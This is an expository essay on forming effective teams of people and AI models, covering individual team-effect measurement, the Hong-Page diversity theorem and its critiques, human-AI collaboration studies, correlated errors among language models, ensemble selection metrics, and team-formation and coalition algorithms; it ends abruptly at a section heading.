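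Suppose Carla works in four groups whose predicted scores are 20, 24, 22 and 18. They score 23, 25, 26 and 18, which is 3, 1, 4 and 0 points above the predictions, or 2 on average. Her teammates may have caused some of this, but she had different ones each time, assigned at random, so over enough groups their effects cancel out. If people picked their own teams, Carla's groups might have scored higher because she was good at finding strong partners.

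The method needs tasks that people can do both alone and in a group. Weidmann and Deming's supplement describes three such tasks, involving optimisation, memory and shapes. It also describes a fourth, cryptography, that served as a check.

Some people consistently caused their groups to do better than predicted. These "team players" scored higher on a test of social intelligence, but did not differ from others in IQ, personality, education or gender. There was also some evidence that their teammates tried harder. Weidmann and Deming concluded that social skills improve a team's performance about as much as IQ does.

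A manager should expect a weaker prediction from any test given in advance than that comparison suggests, because its measure of social skill combined the social intelligence score with the team player effect itself. The researchers knew that effect only because they had already observed each person in several groups.

The method also takes a lot of people's time. Halving the random error in one person's estimate requires four times as many groups, each with several other people. Because teammates change at random, the method estimates a person's average effect on a team, which is little help in predicting whether Carla would get on with Ana.

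AI teammates could reduce the cost of measuring leadership skill. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had people lead groups of AI agents and, separately, several randomly assigned groups of people. The leaders had to solve problems for which each teammate held a different part of the information needed. The study had 249 participants, according to a summary by the American think tank AEI, *Measuring and Building Human Leadership in an AI World* (2025).

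Leaders' results with AI agents had a correlation of 0.81 with their effect on human teams, so the AI test accounted for about two thirds of the variation in that effect. This correlation is far stronger than any in the research on collective intelligence, and the test doesn't require assembling a group of people. Good leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions and took more turns in the conversation.

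The test covers only leadership in a laboratory, though, and mainly the ability to draw information out of others. It may predict less well how a leader would settle a quarrel or keep a team together for a year. In related work on managers, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues found that fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) and skill in economic decisions predicted performance, while gender, age and ethnicity did not. They recommend selecting managers by skill instead of by how much they want to lead.

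### Diversity and ability

A manager who picks the three candidates with the highest scores on these tests could still get a poor team if all three have the same strengths. The best-known argument for choosing people with different strengths is a theorem in Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004).

In the theorem, a problem is a finite set of solutions, each with a value, and exactly one solution is the best. A problem solver is a rule that takes a starting solution and either improves it or leaves it alone. A solver's ability is the average value it reaches over all starting points. A group works in sequence, with each solver starting from the last one's result, until no solver can improve it.

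Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists ten assumptions behind the result. The most important are these:

- All solvers agree on the value of every solution, and no two solutions have the same value.
- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one solver can make an improvement.
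- One solver is better on average than all the others.
- There are unlimited identical copies of each solver.

Romaniega gives an example with four solutions, a, b, c and d, whose values are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1:

| Start | Solver 1 reaches | Solver 2 reaches | Solver 3 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | a | b |
| b | b | c | b |
| c | d | c | c |
| d | d | d | d |
| Average value | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

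Solver 1 is the best on its own, but ten copies of it still score 0.75 because they all get stuck at b. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d. Starting from a, solver 1 moves to b, solver 2 moves to c, and solver 1 moves to d. Even solvers 2 and 3, the two weaker ones, score 0.81 as a pair.

Solvers 1 and 3 are different too, yet together they score only 0.75, no more than solver 1 alone. Solver 3 can improve only on a, and solver 1 already does that. So a new member helps only by making progress somewhere the others are stuck, which being different doesn't guarantee.

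Hong and Page's theorem compares two large groups of solvers from such a pool. Members of the first are drawn at random, while the second contains only the best solvers from a much larger random draw. If the groups and the larger draw are big enough, the random group performs better.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that this follows almost directly from the assumptions. She used a pool of six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws almost certainly produce a group that includes all six solvers, and such a group always finds the best solution. Picking the best fifty from 10,000 throws instead gives fifty copies of the single best solver, which together can do no more than one copy.

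Unlike copies of an algorithm, people divide up work. In Thompson's example, ten copies of an algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, but ten people would divide up the walls. The theorem also needs a large group, and an employer may have only six applicants. Nor does the theorem define diversity. The random group does better because it includes every solver, including the best one.

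Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which avoids the problem of copies. It used 6,840 different search rules for finding the highest of 2,000 random numbers, and ten rules chosen at random beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but disputed the explanation. Hong and Page scored diversity by counting how many entries two rules had in different positions. In Thompson's run, the random group scored 131 out of 135 and the best group scored 120. But when she built groups with the maximum score, they did worse than the typical random group. This measure of diversity therefore did not capture what helped the random groups.

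The result also depends on the problem. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that the best solvers tend to resemble one another, while a random group explores in more directions and is less likely to get stuck. This matters most when the problem has many dead ends and many ways to search. Romaniega removed the copies, changed other assumptions, and proved a theorem in which ability beats diversity. An employer can't use either theorem to decide whom to hire, because the answer depends on which assumptions fit the job.

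Diversity has a clearer benefit when a group estimates a number. Suppose Ana guesses 10 too high and Ben guesses 8 too low. Their average is only 1 too high, because their errors mostly cancel. Hong and Page's diversity prediction theorem states this exactly:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

Here the average squared error is 82 and the variance is 81, which leaves a squared error of 1 for the group's guess. More variety doesn't always help, because adding a member usually changes both terms. If Carla joins and guesses 30 too high, the variance rises from 81 to 241, but the average squared error rises from 82 to 355, so the group's guess is almost 11 too high. Romaniega makes a similar point, that diversity and ability do not play equal roles in the formula.

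In line with this, *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises evidence that diversity has mattered more than ability when groups estimate quantities, but less when they solve difficult technical problems.

The part of the Hong-Page theorem that holds up is that the best individuals don't always make the best group, and that a weaker candidate can be the better choice if they succeed where the others fail. To use this, a manager has to find out where each candidate fails. That is hard with people, but with AI models the manager can simply compare their errors on the same questions. Age, job title or nationality is no substitute, because two people can differ in all three and still fail on the same problems.

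### Putting people and AI together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. These early results were disappointing, because people and AI systems tend to make different mistakes and so ought to make good teams.

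People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse. The combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

A person can lower the score by overruling a more accurate AI system at random. Suppose the system is right in 90% of cases and the person in 70%. If the person overrules the system in a random fifth of cases, the pair is right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. To improve on the AI, the person would have to overrule it mainly in the 10% of cases where it is wrong, and someone less skilled at the task will often struggle to recognise those cases.

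The AI systems in these experiments are now several generations old. Today's systems are better than people at many more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, a person with the final say will more often make the result worse. But people now also use AI differently, by working on a draft or a design with it instead of accepting or rejecting its advice.

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this kind of work in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), a field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. The participants developed ideas for real products, either alone or in pairs that combined a technical specialist with a commercial one. The researchers assigned people at random to these arrangements and to working with or without AI. The table gives the quality of the ideas compared with that of one person without AI, in standard deviations:

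| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | +0.37 |
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.39 |

Giving someone an AI system raised average quality by at least as much as giving them a colleague. For people who already had the AI, adding a colleague raised the average by almost nothing. This may be partly because the AI supplied knowledge that a colleague from the other specialty would have brought. Without the AI, technical and commercial staff working alone mostly proposed ideas from their own specialty, but with it both groups' ideas were more balanced.

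A company that forms teams only to combine two specialisms may therefore need fewer teams. The exception is work where only the best ideas count, because pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas in the top tenth. The experiment had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the people and the AI achieved strong synergy.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Harang Ju and Sinan Aral randomly assigned 2,310 people to create advertisements for a think tank with either another person or an AI agent. The AI agent could send messages and edit text and images. In the first version of the paper, they report that people with AI partners had 60% higher productivity per worker and wrote better text, while pairs of people produced better images. Advertisements from the two kinds of team performed about equally well when the researchers ran them online.

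The 60% gain is per person, and the AI isn't counted as a worker. If two people make ten advertisements together, or five each, a 60% gain means that one person with an AI partner makes eight. The human pair still produces more in total, so the AI is the better partner only if the second person has something else worth doing.

Ju and Aral also varied the agents' personalities in *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025). They wrote prompts for high and low levels of five standard traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They set each trait to high or low at random, which gives 32 possible personalities, and measured the human partners' traits with a questionnaire. The prompts changed how the agents wrote, and for four of the five traits, the prompt had its largest effect on the trait it was meant to change.

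Conscientious people made better images with agents prompted to be open, while extraverted people produced worse text and images, and got fewer clicks, with agents prompted to be conscientious. These results are consistent with Weidmann and Deming's finding that team players have no particular personality, because a trait that helps with one partner and hurts with another can have no effect on average.

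These pairings need confirmation before anyone builds a system around them. Five human traits and five AI traits make 25 combinations, so for each outcome about one would pass the usual significance test by chance, unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The researchers randomised only the agents' traits, so the experiment can show which prompt suits the person already in the job, and changing a prompt is much cheaper than replacing a person. The experiment can't show that hiring a more conscientious person would improve the team, because conscientious people may also differ in other ways, such as experience.

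## Measuring how well AI models complement one another

The simplest way to choose a team of AI models is to pick the highest-scoring ones, but this does not account for whether they fail on the same questions.

### Why the most accurate models can make a poor team

Suppose three models answer true-or-false questions and the majority decides. If the models are identical and each is right 80% of the time, they always vote the same way, so the team also scores 80%. Now take three models that are each right only 75% of the time but have independent errors, so one model's failure on a question makes the others no more likely to fail on it. The majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

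0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.844

The team of weaker models scores 84.4%. If no two of them ever failed on the same question, their vote would always be right. But if exactly two of them failed on every question that any of them missed, the team would score 62.5%, less than any of its members. Three models that are each 75% accurate can therefore score anywhere from 62.5% to 100% as a team.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that if errors are independent, the best team of a given size for true-or-false questions consists of the most accurate models. For example, three independent models that are each 80% accurate would together score 89.6%. Picking the top scorers can therefore go wrong only when errors are related. Turkmen and colleagues illustrate this with a medical question about transport inside nerve cells. A team made up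 almost entirely of GPT models, with an average accuracy of 81%, got it wrong, while a mixed team averaging 72% got it right by three votes to one.

### How much real models' errors overlap

Large surveys also find that models share their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

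Newer tests give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a test of bioengineering knowledge, the three most accurate models voting together scored 90.0%, the same as the best one alone. Adding the next two raised the score to 91.1%, a gain of about four questions out of 359.

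The legal researchers blame shared errors for the poor vote, but weak members can cause the same problem by outvoting a strong one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, formed all 455 trios from 15 models. On hard questions, the majority vote scored on average 10 points lower than the trio's best member. Different errors help only when the models are good enough. When Chen compared models of roughly similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by about 2.7 points.

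Programs written by AI also tend to fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems and discarded the programs that failed a few basic tests. Voting among five of the remaining programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91 (1 is perfect), or 44% of the gain that independent errors would have brought. When the same model wrote all five programs, the share was only 24%. Asking the models for unconventional solutions or step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference.

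Models' errors overlap partly because the models learn from much of the same text and so pick up the same misconceptions. Some questions also have a tempting wrong answer, and some are hard for everyone. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs shared even more failures on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows.

### Scoring a team before it exists

In *Which Models Work Well Together?*, Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a method for choosing a team of models from records of each model working alone. They used 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each has seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

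For each benchmark, the researchers set aside up to 1,068 questions for choosing the team and tested it on others. They recorded each model's accuracy and the probability it gave to every answer option. To measure shared errors, they counted four kinds of question for every pair of models:

- N₁₁, which both models got right
- N₀₀, which both got wrong
- N₁₀, which only the first got right
- N₀₁, which only the second got right

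Yule's Q combines these counts:

Q = (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N₁₁N₀₀ + N₁₀N₀₁)

Q runs from −1 to 1. It is zero if the errors are independent and positive if the models tend to fail together. Here are the results of two models, A and B, that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 70 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 10 | 10 |

Their Q is (700 − 100)/(700 + 100) = 0.75. Another model, C, gets 75 questions right. A and C are both right on 60 questions, only A on 20, only C on 15, and neither on 5, so their Q is (300 − 300)/(300 + 300) = 0. C is less accurate than B, but A and C both fail on half as many questions as A and B do.

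Q takes no account of which wrong answers the models prefer. For that, Teng and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the options. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, then

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

The entropy H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ measures uncertainty in bits. The divergence is 0 if the models assign identical probabilities and 1 if they put all their probability on different options.

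Suppose the right answer is option 1. One model gives 50% to option 1 and 50% to option 2, while the other gives 50% to option 1 and 50% to option 3. Each has an entropy of 1 bit, and their average (50%, 25%, 25%) has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so the divergence is 0.5 bits. Each model alone ties the right answer with a wrong one, but the average gives the right answer twice the probability of either wrong one. A high divergence isn't always useful, because a model that gives high probability to wrong answers also diverges from a good one.

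The team's score combines all three measures:

score = z(average accuracy) + 0.13 × z(1 − average Q) + 0.05 × z(average JSD)

Q and JSD are averaged over all pairs in the team. The function z puts the measures on a common scale: z(u) = (u − μ)/(σ/√n), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in the candidate pool and n is the number of members or pairs in the average. The researchers found the weights by trying different values on the questions they had set aside.

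This score depends mostly on accuracy. If the average accuracy of a team of three drops by a tenth of a standard deviation, its errors must become less related by about three quarters of a standard deviation to keep the score from falling, ignoring the small divergence term.

Finally, a program searches for the three-model team with the highest score. It starts with one model, then twice adds whichever model raises the score most. It does this starting from each of the 11 models and keeps the best team it finds. This greedy search saves time with large pools, but 11 models form only 165 trios, so a program could score them all.

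### What the method gained

Across seven multiple-choice benchmarks, the chosen teams scored 75.52%, compared with 74.72% for teams chosen by accuracy alone. The gain of 0.80 points is small but unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.16). Both methods chose the same team on four benchmarks, and the average gain on the other three was 1.87 points. On common-sense questions, for example, the method replaced a model that scored 75.9% alone with one that scored 74.4%, and the team improved from 81.7% to 84.2%.

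These scores come from a program that learned how much weight to give each member's answers. With a simpler rule that multiplies the members' probabilities, teams chosen by accuracy alone scored 75.00%. The new method's gain over the best result for accuracy-only selection is therefore only about half a point. On six further benchmarks, the new method's advantage was 0.31 points with the learned rule, and it did slightly worse with the multiplication rule. The much older GPT-4o scored 79.1% alone on the original seven benchmarks, so a better model would have helped more than a better choice of team.

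A more direct approach is to calculate how any trio would have voted, which a program can do without running the models again once it has every model's answers. Teng and colleagues tested an older method of this kind, which builds a team by checking the combined score on practice questions. It did worse than their own method on the original benchmarks. On the six additional benchmarks, it did better with two of the four rules for combining answers, worse with one and equally well with the fourth.

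Measures based on pairs have another weakness, because they can miss how three or more models behave together. Consider two teams of three models answering four questions:

| Question | Models that fail in team 1 | Models that fail in team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both teams, every model is right half the time and every pair has a Q of zero. Yet the majority is right on only one question in team 1 and on three in team 2. Someone who could always identify the right member would do better with team 1, because at least one of its models is right on every question.

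Chen shows that pairwise correlations between models cannot determine β, the share of questions on which all the models fail. Any method that picks one of the models' answers can have an accuracy of at most 1 − β. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, 67 models all failed on 5.2%, about 2.5 times the share that a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted. That figure rests on only 17 problems. Anyone choosing a team should still count these joint failures directly, which requires no extra tests.

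### Learning from groups at work

Yule's Q and the divergence are calculated from models working alone, so they can't measure how well two agents would share a task or correct each other's work. In *Modeling and Learning Synergy for Team Formation with Heterogeneous Agents*, Liemhetcharat and Veloso (2012) learned how well agents work together from the results of actual groups. They represented the agents as points in a graph, with lines connecting some of them. The distance d between two agents is the number of lines on the shortest path between them, and agents that are close together work well together.

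Each agent also has an ability. The value of a pair is

w(d) × (ability of the first + ability of the second)

where w is a weight that falls with distance, such as 1/d. A team's value is the average over all its pairs. (In the full model, an ability is a normal distribution, which also allows for variation between attempts.)

Two agents that each have an ability of 5 and are one step apart have a value of 10. If a third agent with an ability of 23 joins them but is four steps from both, the two new pairs each have a value of 28/4 = 7, so the team's value falls to (10 + 7 + 7)/3 = 8. A third agent with an ability of 20 that is one step from both would instead raise the team's value to (10 + 25 + 25)/3 = 20.

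To learn the graph, a program starts with random lines and calculates the abilities that best fit the observed results. It then adds or removes one line and checks whether the new graph fits them better. It keeps most improvements and occasionally keeps a worse graph to avoid getting stuck.

Liemhetcharat and Veloso tested this only in simulations. With ten agents, they generated 100 results for every pair and trio, 16,500 in all, and used the learned graph to choose teams of five. These teams scored 99.95 on a scale from 0 for the worst possible team to 100 for the best. However, the simulated results came from a hidden synergy graph, so the model's assumptions were bound to be true. In a harder test, with simulated robots that followed different rules, the chosen teams still scored between 93 and 97.

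The graph can't represent every set of relationships. If Ana works well with both Ben and Carla and is one step from each, then Ben and Carla are at most two steps apart, even if they can't work together at all.

The methods differ most in what they need to observe:

| Measure | What someone must observe | Does it cover working together? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Each model's results alone | No |
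| Yule's Q | Each model's results alone, on the same questions | No |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | The probability each model gives to every option | No |
| Synergy graph | Repeated results of pairs and trios | Yes |

Measuring 11 models by their solo work takes 11 sets of results, while observing every pair and trio means testing 220 groups. The divergence is also hard to calculate for commercial models that don't disclose their probabilities. Solo results are enough for a team that only votes. A synergy graph is worth the extra testing when members will work on the task together, though it suits software agents better than people, who can't repeat a task a hundred times with every possible partner.

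### Why more of the same model stops helping

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) use information theory in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* to explain why adding copies of a good model soon stops helping. The uncertainty about an answer Y given a question X is written H(Y|X). Together, the agents' outputs can remove at most this much uncertainty. Each output contributes only what the earlier ones did not, so an agent that repeats another's reasoning adds almost nothing.

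Yang and colleagues therefore count independent lines of evidence, which they call effective channels (K). If each new channel has a probability α of supplying any missing piece of evidence, the share of uncertainty left after K channels is at most (1 − α)ᴷ. With α = 0.5, at most 50% is left after one channel, 25% after two and 12.5% after three. Returns diminish even when every agent is different, and they diminish faster with copies of the same agent, because K hardly grows. This pattern follows from the assumption about how channels supply evidence, so it needs experimental support.

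The researchers tested teams built from three models with seven or eight billion parameters each on seven benchmarks. Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four members, and mixed teams at about eight. Two agents with different models and role prompts scored 67.7% by voting, while sixteen identical agents scored 65.3%. But the 65.3% is an average over the three models, so the comparison doesn't show that two different agents beat sixteen copies of the best model.

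Since K depends on the right answers, Yang and colleagues also propose an estimate, K\*, that doesn't need them. A program turns each output into a vector, measures how similar the vectors are, and calculates roughly how many distinct directions they cover. For two outputs, K\* is 1 if they are identical and 2 if they are unrelated. A similarity of 0.8 gives about 1.4. Here are the results for voting teams on ARC, a set of science questions:

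| Team | K\* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Same model, different role prompts | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models, same prompt | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and role prompts | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Giving copies of a model different role prompts raised K\* more than using different models did, but hardly improved accuracy. K\* seems to respond partly to differences in wording, so it is a poor basis for choosing between two teams. Telling one copy to be a mathematician and another a logician may change how their answers look without making their errors differ.

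Turkmen and colleagues calculate what would happen with an unlimited number of models. If every model has accuracy a and every pair has the same correlation ρ in its underlying tendency to fail, then even the best way of combining their answers has an error rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.5, the team would still be wrong 11.7% of the time. Models with an accuracy of only 75% but a correlation of 0.2 would get this down to 6.6%. A large team can therefore afford weaker members if their errors are different enough, much like the solvers in the Hong-Page theorem.

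### From multiple-choice questions to long tasks

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which can make models look more complementary than they are. If ten models guess at random on a question with four options, there is a 94% chance that at least one will be right. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without the answer options. At least one model was right on almost every question with the options, but without them there were 10 questions that no model got right.

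For long tasks with tools, the best evidence comes from coding. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that agents solve by editing code. The leading systems it compared were all from 2025 or earlier. In a typical pair, the stronger system solved 93.5% of the problems that the weaker one solved, compared with about 77% expected by chance.

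The best system solved 396 problems, the top two together solved 414, and the top ten solved 449. The other nine systems solved about half of the 104 problems that the best one missed, although Liu and colleagues call these gains small. A team could reach these combined totals only if it recognised the right solution each time. Some of the gain may be luck, since a second run of the best system might have solved some of the problems it missed.

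*Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) also found that small models sometimes solve problems that large ones miss. The gains can be larger when a team can keep everything its members find instead of choosing between their answers. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models searching benchmarks for errors together found 20 of 24 known problems, while the best single model found 13. However, a longer list of suspected errors takes more time to check.

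Yule's Q should also work for long tasks, because it needs only a pass or a fail for each one. The Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't work for them, because they have no fixed list of options to compare. Teng and colleagues suggest instead measuring how different the outputs are, but they haven't tested this.

A manager would also have to test each model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and controls how it works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved from 168 to 317 problems on SWE-bench depending on the scaffold, and the best scaffold for one model was not always the best for another. A record of a model's errors under one scaffold may therefore be a poor guide to its errors under another.

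Long tasks are also expensive to run, so there will be fewer results to learn from. Suppose two agents each pass 24 of 30 tasks. If they have three failures in common, Q is 0.75, but if they have two, it is 0.43. A single task can therefore change whether a pair looks redundant or fairly complementary.

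## Algorithms for choosing the members

A program can score every possible team from a small pool of AI models. But a company with 5,000 employees can form about 26 quadrillion teams of five, so the program has to find a good team while scoring only a tiny fraction of them. The method depends on whether the program is choosing one team for one task or dividing everyone into teams.

### Covering the skills

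The simplest version of the problem starts with a list of skills that the task requires. In an example from Lappas, Liu and Terzi's *Finding a Team of Experts in Social Networks* (2009), a manager needs people who between them know algorithms, software engineering, distributed systems and web programming. There are five candidates:

| Candidate | Skills |
|---|---|
| a | algorithms |
| b | web programming |
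| c | software engineering, distributed systems |
| d | software engineering |
| e | software engineering, distributed systems, web programming |

Finding the smallest team that has every required skill is the set cover problem. Nobody here has all four skills, but a and e together do, so the smallest team has two members.

A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds whoever has the most skills that the team still lacks. Here it picks e, who has three, and then a. It can also choose a larger team than necessary, because it never reconsiders a choice. Suppose a task needs skills 1 to 6. One candidate has skills 1, 2 and 3, another has 4, 5 and 6, and a third has 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy algorithm picks the third candidate first and then needs both of the others, although the first two candidates have all six skills between them.

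Terzi explains in *Algorithms for Team Formation*, a set of lecture slides, that in the worst case the ratio of the greedy team's size to the smallest possible team's size grows only with the logarithm of the number of skills that the most versatile candidate has. If nobody has more than ten skills, the greedy team is never more than 2.93 times as large as the smallest one.

Set cover greatly simplifies the value function by assuming that a team is worth 1 if it has every required skill and 0 if it doesn't. A second web programmer adds nothing, and a brilliant programmer counts the same as an adequate one. A manager can set a minimum level for each skill, but everyone above it still counts the same.

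### Adding the cost of communication

In this example, a and e also can't work together. Lappas and colleagues therefore place the candidates in a network. A link joins two people who can work together, and its weight is low if they do so easily. The distance between two people is the total weight of the links on the shortest path between them, and a team's diameter is the largest distance between any two members. The aim is to find a team that covers all the skills and has the smallest possible diameter.

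In Terzi's version of the example, links of weight 1 connect a, b and c to one another, but a has no link to e. The team of a, b and c has every skill and a diameter of 1, so it is the better team despite being larger.

An algorithm called RarestFirst finds it in three steps:

1. List the candidates who have each required skill, and find the skill that the fewest people have. The team must include at least one of them.
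2. For each person with that rarest skill, find the nearest person who has each of the other skills, and note the distance to the farthest of these.
3. Pick the person for whom this distance is smallest. The team consists of that person, the nearest people found in step 2, and anyone on the paths that connect them.

The rarest skill in the example is algorithms, which only a knows. The nearest web programmer is b, at a distance of 1 from a. c has the other two skills and is also at a distance of 1, so the team is a, b and c. If several people had known algorithms, the program would have compared the distances for each of them.

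The diameter of a RarestFirst team is at most 2D, where D is the smallest possible diameter. The best possible team must include someone with the rarest skill, and that person is within D of somebody with each of the other skills. RarestFirst considers this person too, so whoever it picks must do at least as well and be within D of everyone else on the team. Any two members are therefore at most 2D apart, going through the person it picked.

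RarestFirst can choose a team with twice the smallest possible diameter. Suppose a task needs a statistician, a lawyer and a programmer, and Ana is the only statistician. Two lawyers and two programmers are each linked to Ana, but only one of the lawyers is linked to one of the programmers. RarestFirst uses only distances from Ana, so it may pick a lawyer and a programmer who aren't linked to each other. That team has a diameter of 2, although a team with a diameter of 1 was available.

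### What NP-hardness rules out

Set cover and the team-formation problem with communication costs are both NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely, no algorithm can solve every case exactly in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

NP-hardness describes the worst case as problems grow, and a manager with an ordinary problem may never meet that case. Thirty candidates form about a billion groups, and a computer can check them all. A large pool is also manageable if the task needs few skills. If it needs four, and twenty people have each skill, there are only 160,000 ways to pick one person per skill. An NP-hard problem can also have fast methods with a guarantee on the quality of the result, such as RarestFirst.

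### Testing the method on computer scientists

Lappas and colleagues tried their algorithms on 5,508 authors of computer science papers. They counted a word as an author's skill if it appeared in the titles of at least two of the author's papers, and linked two authors if they had written at least two papers together. Each task was a random set of 2 to 20 skills.

Choosing by skills alone gave the smallest teams but often left members with no connection to one another, even when a connected team existed. RarestFirst tended to produce large teams, which is a weakness of the diameter as a measure, because someone with a link to every member can join without increasing it. The other measure is the total weight of the links needed to connect everyone. For a, b and c this total is 2, and a fourth member would always raise it. The algorithm for this measure generally found smaller teams than RarestFirst.

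Lappas and colleagues also used the titles of ten highly cited papers as tasks. For Sergey Brin and Larry Page's paper on the Google search engine, RarestFirst selected seven other people. For a paper on association rules by Rakesh Agrawal and Ramakrishnan Srikant, it selected Agrawal alone. They took the overlap with real authors as evidence that the method works. But the skills and links came from the same publication records, which makes some overlap likely, and none of the selected teams did any work.

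Later researchers adapted the problem to other needs. *Multi-team Formation System for Collaborative Crowdsourcing* (2025) lists versions that measure everyone's distance from a project leader, require several people with the same skill, set a budget for pay, or limit the team's size. Terzi describes a version for tasks that arrive one after another, in which the program considers how many teams each person is already on to avoid putting the same popular experts on every team.

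### Dividing everyone into groups

A rescue service that splits its responders into crews has to put everyone somewhere, and the best crew for one job may use up people whom the other crews need. Computer scientists call this problem coalition structure generation. The aim is to divide the agents into groups that don't overlap so that the sum of the groups' values is as high as possible. (The highest total can still leave one group much weaker than the rest, which would be a poor result for student teams.)

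Four agents can be divided into groups in 15 ways, ten in 115,975, and twenty in about 52 trillion. Rahwan and colleagues describe dynamic programming, which avoids checking every division by first finding the best division of each small group, then reusing those answers for larger ones.

Let f(C) be the highest total that the members of C can achieve, whether they stay together or split up. For a single agent, this is just the agent's own value. For a larger group,

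f(C) = max(v(C), best split of C)

where the best split is the highest f(C′) + f(C″) over all the ways of cutting C into two parts, C′ and C″. Cutting into two is enough, because f already allows for dividing each part further.

In the survey's example, agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 are worth 30, 40, 25 and 45 alone. The program works down this table:

| Group | Value together | Best split | f |
|---|---|---|---|
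| 1, 2 | 50 | 30 + 40 = 70 | 70 |
| 1, 3 | 60 | 30 + 25 = 55 | 60 |
| 1, 4 | 80 | 30 + 45 = 75 | 80 |
| 2, 3 | 55 | 40 + 25 = 65 | 65 |
| 2, 4 | 70 | 40 + 45 = 85 | 85 |
| 3, 4 | 80 | 25 + 45 = 70 | 80 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 90 | {2} and {1, 3}: 40 + 60 = 100 | 100 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 120 | {2} and {1, 4}: 40 + 80 = 120 | 120 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 100 | {1} and {3, 4}: 30 + 80 = 110 | 110 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 115 | {2} and {3, 4}: 40 + 80 = 120 | 120 |
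| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 140 | {1, 2} and {3, 4}: 70 + 80 = 150 | 150 |

The best total is 150. To find the groups that achieve it, the program reads the table backwards. It splits the four agents into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, then splits {1, 2} again because agents 1 and 2 do better apart, which leaves {1}, {2} and {3, 4}. Keeping all four together would yield 140, as would having each work alone.

When this method compares splits, each agent is in C′, in C″ or outside the group. With three possibilities per agent, the work for n agents grows as O(3ⁿ), so each additional agent triples it. In *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search*, Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2024) report that an improved version took 1.7 seconds for 20 agents and 3,390 seconds, almost an hour, for 27. At that rate, 30 agents would take about a day. They also run it alongside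 other searches that can rule out whole classes of divisions, which often gives an answer sooner but doesn't change the worst case.

A method with a better theoretical worst case can be far slower in practice. Rahwan and colleagues mention one whose theoretical running time grows only as 2ⁿ for n agents, but it multiplies numbers with hundreds or thousands of digits. It takes several months for 15 agents, while a streamlined form of dynamic programming takes 0.01 seconds.

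An algorithm can have far fewer groups to compare when the members are AI agents, because many of them may be copies of the same model. Thirty different agents can form more than a billion groups. But if the thirty are ten copies each of three models, a group is fully described by how many copies of each model it contains, so there are only 1,330 distinct groups.

### When there is no time for an exact answer

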